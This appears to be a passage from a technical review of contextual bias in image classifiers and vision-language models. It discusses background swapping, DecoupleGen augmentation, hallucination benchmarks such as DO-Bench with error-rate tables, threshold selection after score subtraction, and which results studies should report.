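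If a team can retrain its classifier, it can add training images that break the usual pairings of foreground and background. One way is to cut out the foregrounds, fill the holes they leave in the backgrounds, and recombine the two at random. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) does this with two sets of masks, using a separate threshold for each to keep scenery out of the foregrounds and birds out of the backgrounds.

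Simple recombination works less well when the object and context interact. If someone cuts out a skier, the skis may be left floating. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026) introduces DecoupleGen, which regenerates the whole picture. For each training picture, a diffusion model learns new word tokens for the object, its usual companion and the rest of the scene. The method then prompts the model for the object in that scene without the companion, or with a different one. It uses a segmentation model to find and discard pictures that still show the usual companion.

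They trained a ResNet-50 on COCO-Stuff with and without these pictures. The first two columns cover 20 object categories that usually appear with a particular companion. All figures are mean average precision:

| Training | Usual companion absent | Usual companion present | All 171 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.10 | 64.80 | 55.97 |
| More weight on unusual pictures | 28.21 | 59.89 | 55.44 |
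| 18,000 inpainted pictures | 25.34 | 64.77 | 55.85 |
| 18,000 DecoupleGen pictures | 27.20 | 65.56 | 56.37 |
| 96,000 DecoupleGen pictures | 29.52 | 66.43 | 57.00 |

Reweighting gains four points on unfamiliar pairings but loses five on familiar ones, while DecoupleGen improves both. The comparison at 18,000 pictures controls for the amount of extra data, and the team reports the variation between runs, so the result is stronger evidence than a single best score. Removing the segmentation check lowered the score for objects without their companions from 27.20 to 25.73.

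On a larger version of NICO, with 60 classes and six contexts, adding 229,000 generated pictures raised overall accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8% and worst-group accuracy from 35.0% to 49.2%. An earlier method that used classifier feedback to guide generation achieved the same worst-group accuracy. Ordinary generated pictures did not help, so the number of added pictures alone doesn't explain the gain.

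DecoupleGen also has drawbacks. It needs labelled regions, a separate fine-tuning run for each source picture, and a newly trained classifier. It introduces new pairings, such as apples with dining tables, and it only narrows the gap between the two kinds of COCO-Stuff pictures from 40.7 to 36.9 points. A user who cannot retrain CLIP would still need a correction at test time. But the results do show that recognition can improve in unusual contexts without getting worse in familiar ones.

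### Separating false alarms from missed objects

Every Waterbirds picture contains a bird, so the dataset cannot be used to measure how often a classifier reports an absent object. Pictures with the object removed make this measurement possible. In the HII-DPO study, Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on their benchmark of photographs with an object masked out. The model wrongly answered "yes" in 52.2% of cases when asked whether the missing object was visible, and mentioned the object in 68.6% of cases when asked to describe the picture.

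Training on similar pictures lowered these rates to 28.1% and 18.8%. A stronger method, which added the masked pictures to an existing training set and paired each with its original, lowered them to 13.5% and 8.6%. It also reduced scores on four tests of general ability by 0.4 to 1.4 points, compared with training on the same set without the pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had become too cautious and described less. Their benchmark can't detect this by itself, because a model that always answered "no" would make no errors on it.

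A complete test therefore also needs objects that are present but out of place. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of test in 124 generated scenes. Each scene contains an out-of-place object, and an image editor has removed another object that belongs there. The model answers yes-or-no questions about whether each object is present. Answering no for the out-of-place object is a miss, and answering yes for the removed one is a false alarm.

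The design has ten questions per scene. Four concern the out-of-place object in the full picture and four concern the removed object. In each set of four, one question is neutral and the other three follow increasingly certain statements, such as "I believe there is no object in the image". The last two questions are neutral and concern a closer view of the out-of-place object, first with its neighbours and then alone.

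Wang and colleagues publish accuracy, precision, recall and the share of "yes" answers. These figures are enough to calculate both error rates (%):

| Model | Missed objects | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 | 19.3 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.5 | 4.0 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.0 | 8.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.9 | 3.2 | 72.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.5 | 61.9 | 37.7 |

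The first three models have similar accuracy but make different errors. Gemini 3 Flash misses the fewest objects but has far more false alarms than GPT-5.2. A user who wants to avoid reporting absent objects would prefer GPT-5.2, even though its accuracy is lower. All three are now behind the leading systems, which may do better.

The accuracy column needs some caution because the figures for the first four models imply that the object is present in about 67% of questions, while the design specifies 60%. Wang and colleagues may have left out some questions about removed objects or some invalid answers. The discrepancy affects the two error rates less than accuracy, because each covers only one kind of object.

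Closer views, which remove most of the misleading scene, reduced misses for most models, but some errors remained. Averaged over the two closer views, GPT-5.2 missed 12.5% of the objects, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 11.3% and Gemini 3 Flash missed 7.3%.

However, DO-Bench doesn't isolate the effect of the scene. The "context" it varies is the statement before the question, while the picture stays the same. The printed statements also all say the object is absent, which is correct for a removed object. Unless the actual test reversed the wording, they should discourage false alarms rather than provoke them. Asking only the neutral question, and also showing the same object in a usual scene, would measure the scene's influence more directly.

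Wang and colleagues checked whether traces of the editing caused the false alarms. Across ten models, they found no significant correlation between how visible the traces were and the number of false alarms. The main trends also appeared in a smaller test based on 50 real photographs.

### Setting a threshold after subtraction

To apply this kind of test to CLIP, a researcher needs a threshold above which the classifier reports an object. Subtraction changes the scores, so the old threshold may no longer suit them. In this invented example, the sea alone gives "albatross" a score of 1.5 and the forest gives it zero:

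| Picture | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred albatross at sea | 2.2 | 1.45 | 0.7 |
| Blurred albatross over a forest | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Empty sea | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

Without subtraction, no threshold classifies all three pictures correctly, because the empty sea scores higher than the albatross over the forest. With k = 0.5, a threshold of 1 classifies them all correctly. With k = 1, the same threshold misses the albatross at sea, but a threshold of 0.5 works.

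If the researcher kept the threshold at 1, full subtraction would seem to miss more objects than necessary. It is fairer to choose a threshold for each coefficient on validation images, so that every version has the same false-alarm rate, and then compare the missed objects on the test images.

### Results to report

A study of a context correction should report at least these results, for both the plain and the corrected classifier:

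| Result | Pictures needed | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and number of pictures in every group | All pairings of object and context | A worst group that changes, or one too small to trust |
| Accuracy on familiar pairings | Objects in their usual contexts | Loss of useful context |
| False alarms | Scenes with the object removed | Context that still produces a detection |
| Missed objects | The same objects in usual and unusual contexts | A classifier that has become too cautious |
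| Ordinary accuracy | A standard test set such as ImageNet | Harm to tasks the correction was not designed for |
| Accuracy at each suppression coefficient | All of the above | A gain that depends on one chosen setting |

CounterfactualCLIP's published results cover the first two rows for Waterbirds. Peng and colleagues use ImageNet to test which parts of CLIP matter, but they don't report the corrected classifier's accuracy on it. They plot the complete method's overall accuracy on Waterbirds against the coefficient.

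A more useful graph would have one line per group, with the coefficient running from 0 to 1.5. A second graph would show subtraction without the averaging over other backgrounds. The researchers should mark the coefficient they chose on validation pictures before testing. Readers could then see how many more familiar pictures the classifier gets wrong for each gain on unfamiliar ones, and choose a different coefficient if their own mix of familiar and unfamiliar pictures is different.

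The report should also count the pictures that the correction fixes and those it spoils. If it fixes 60 pictures in a group of 642 and spoils 40, the net gain is 20 pictures, or 3.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40) = 10 pictures, or 1.6 points. If it fixed 20 and spoiled none, the net gain would be the same, but the standard error would be less than half as large.
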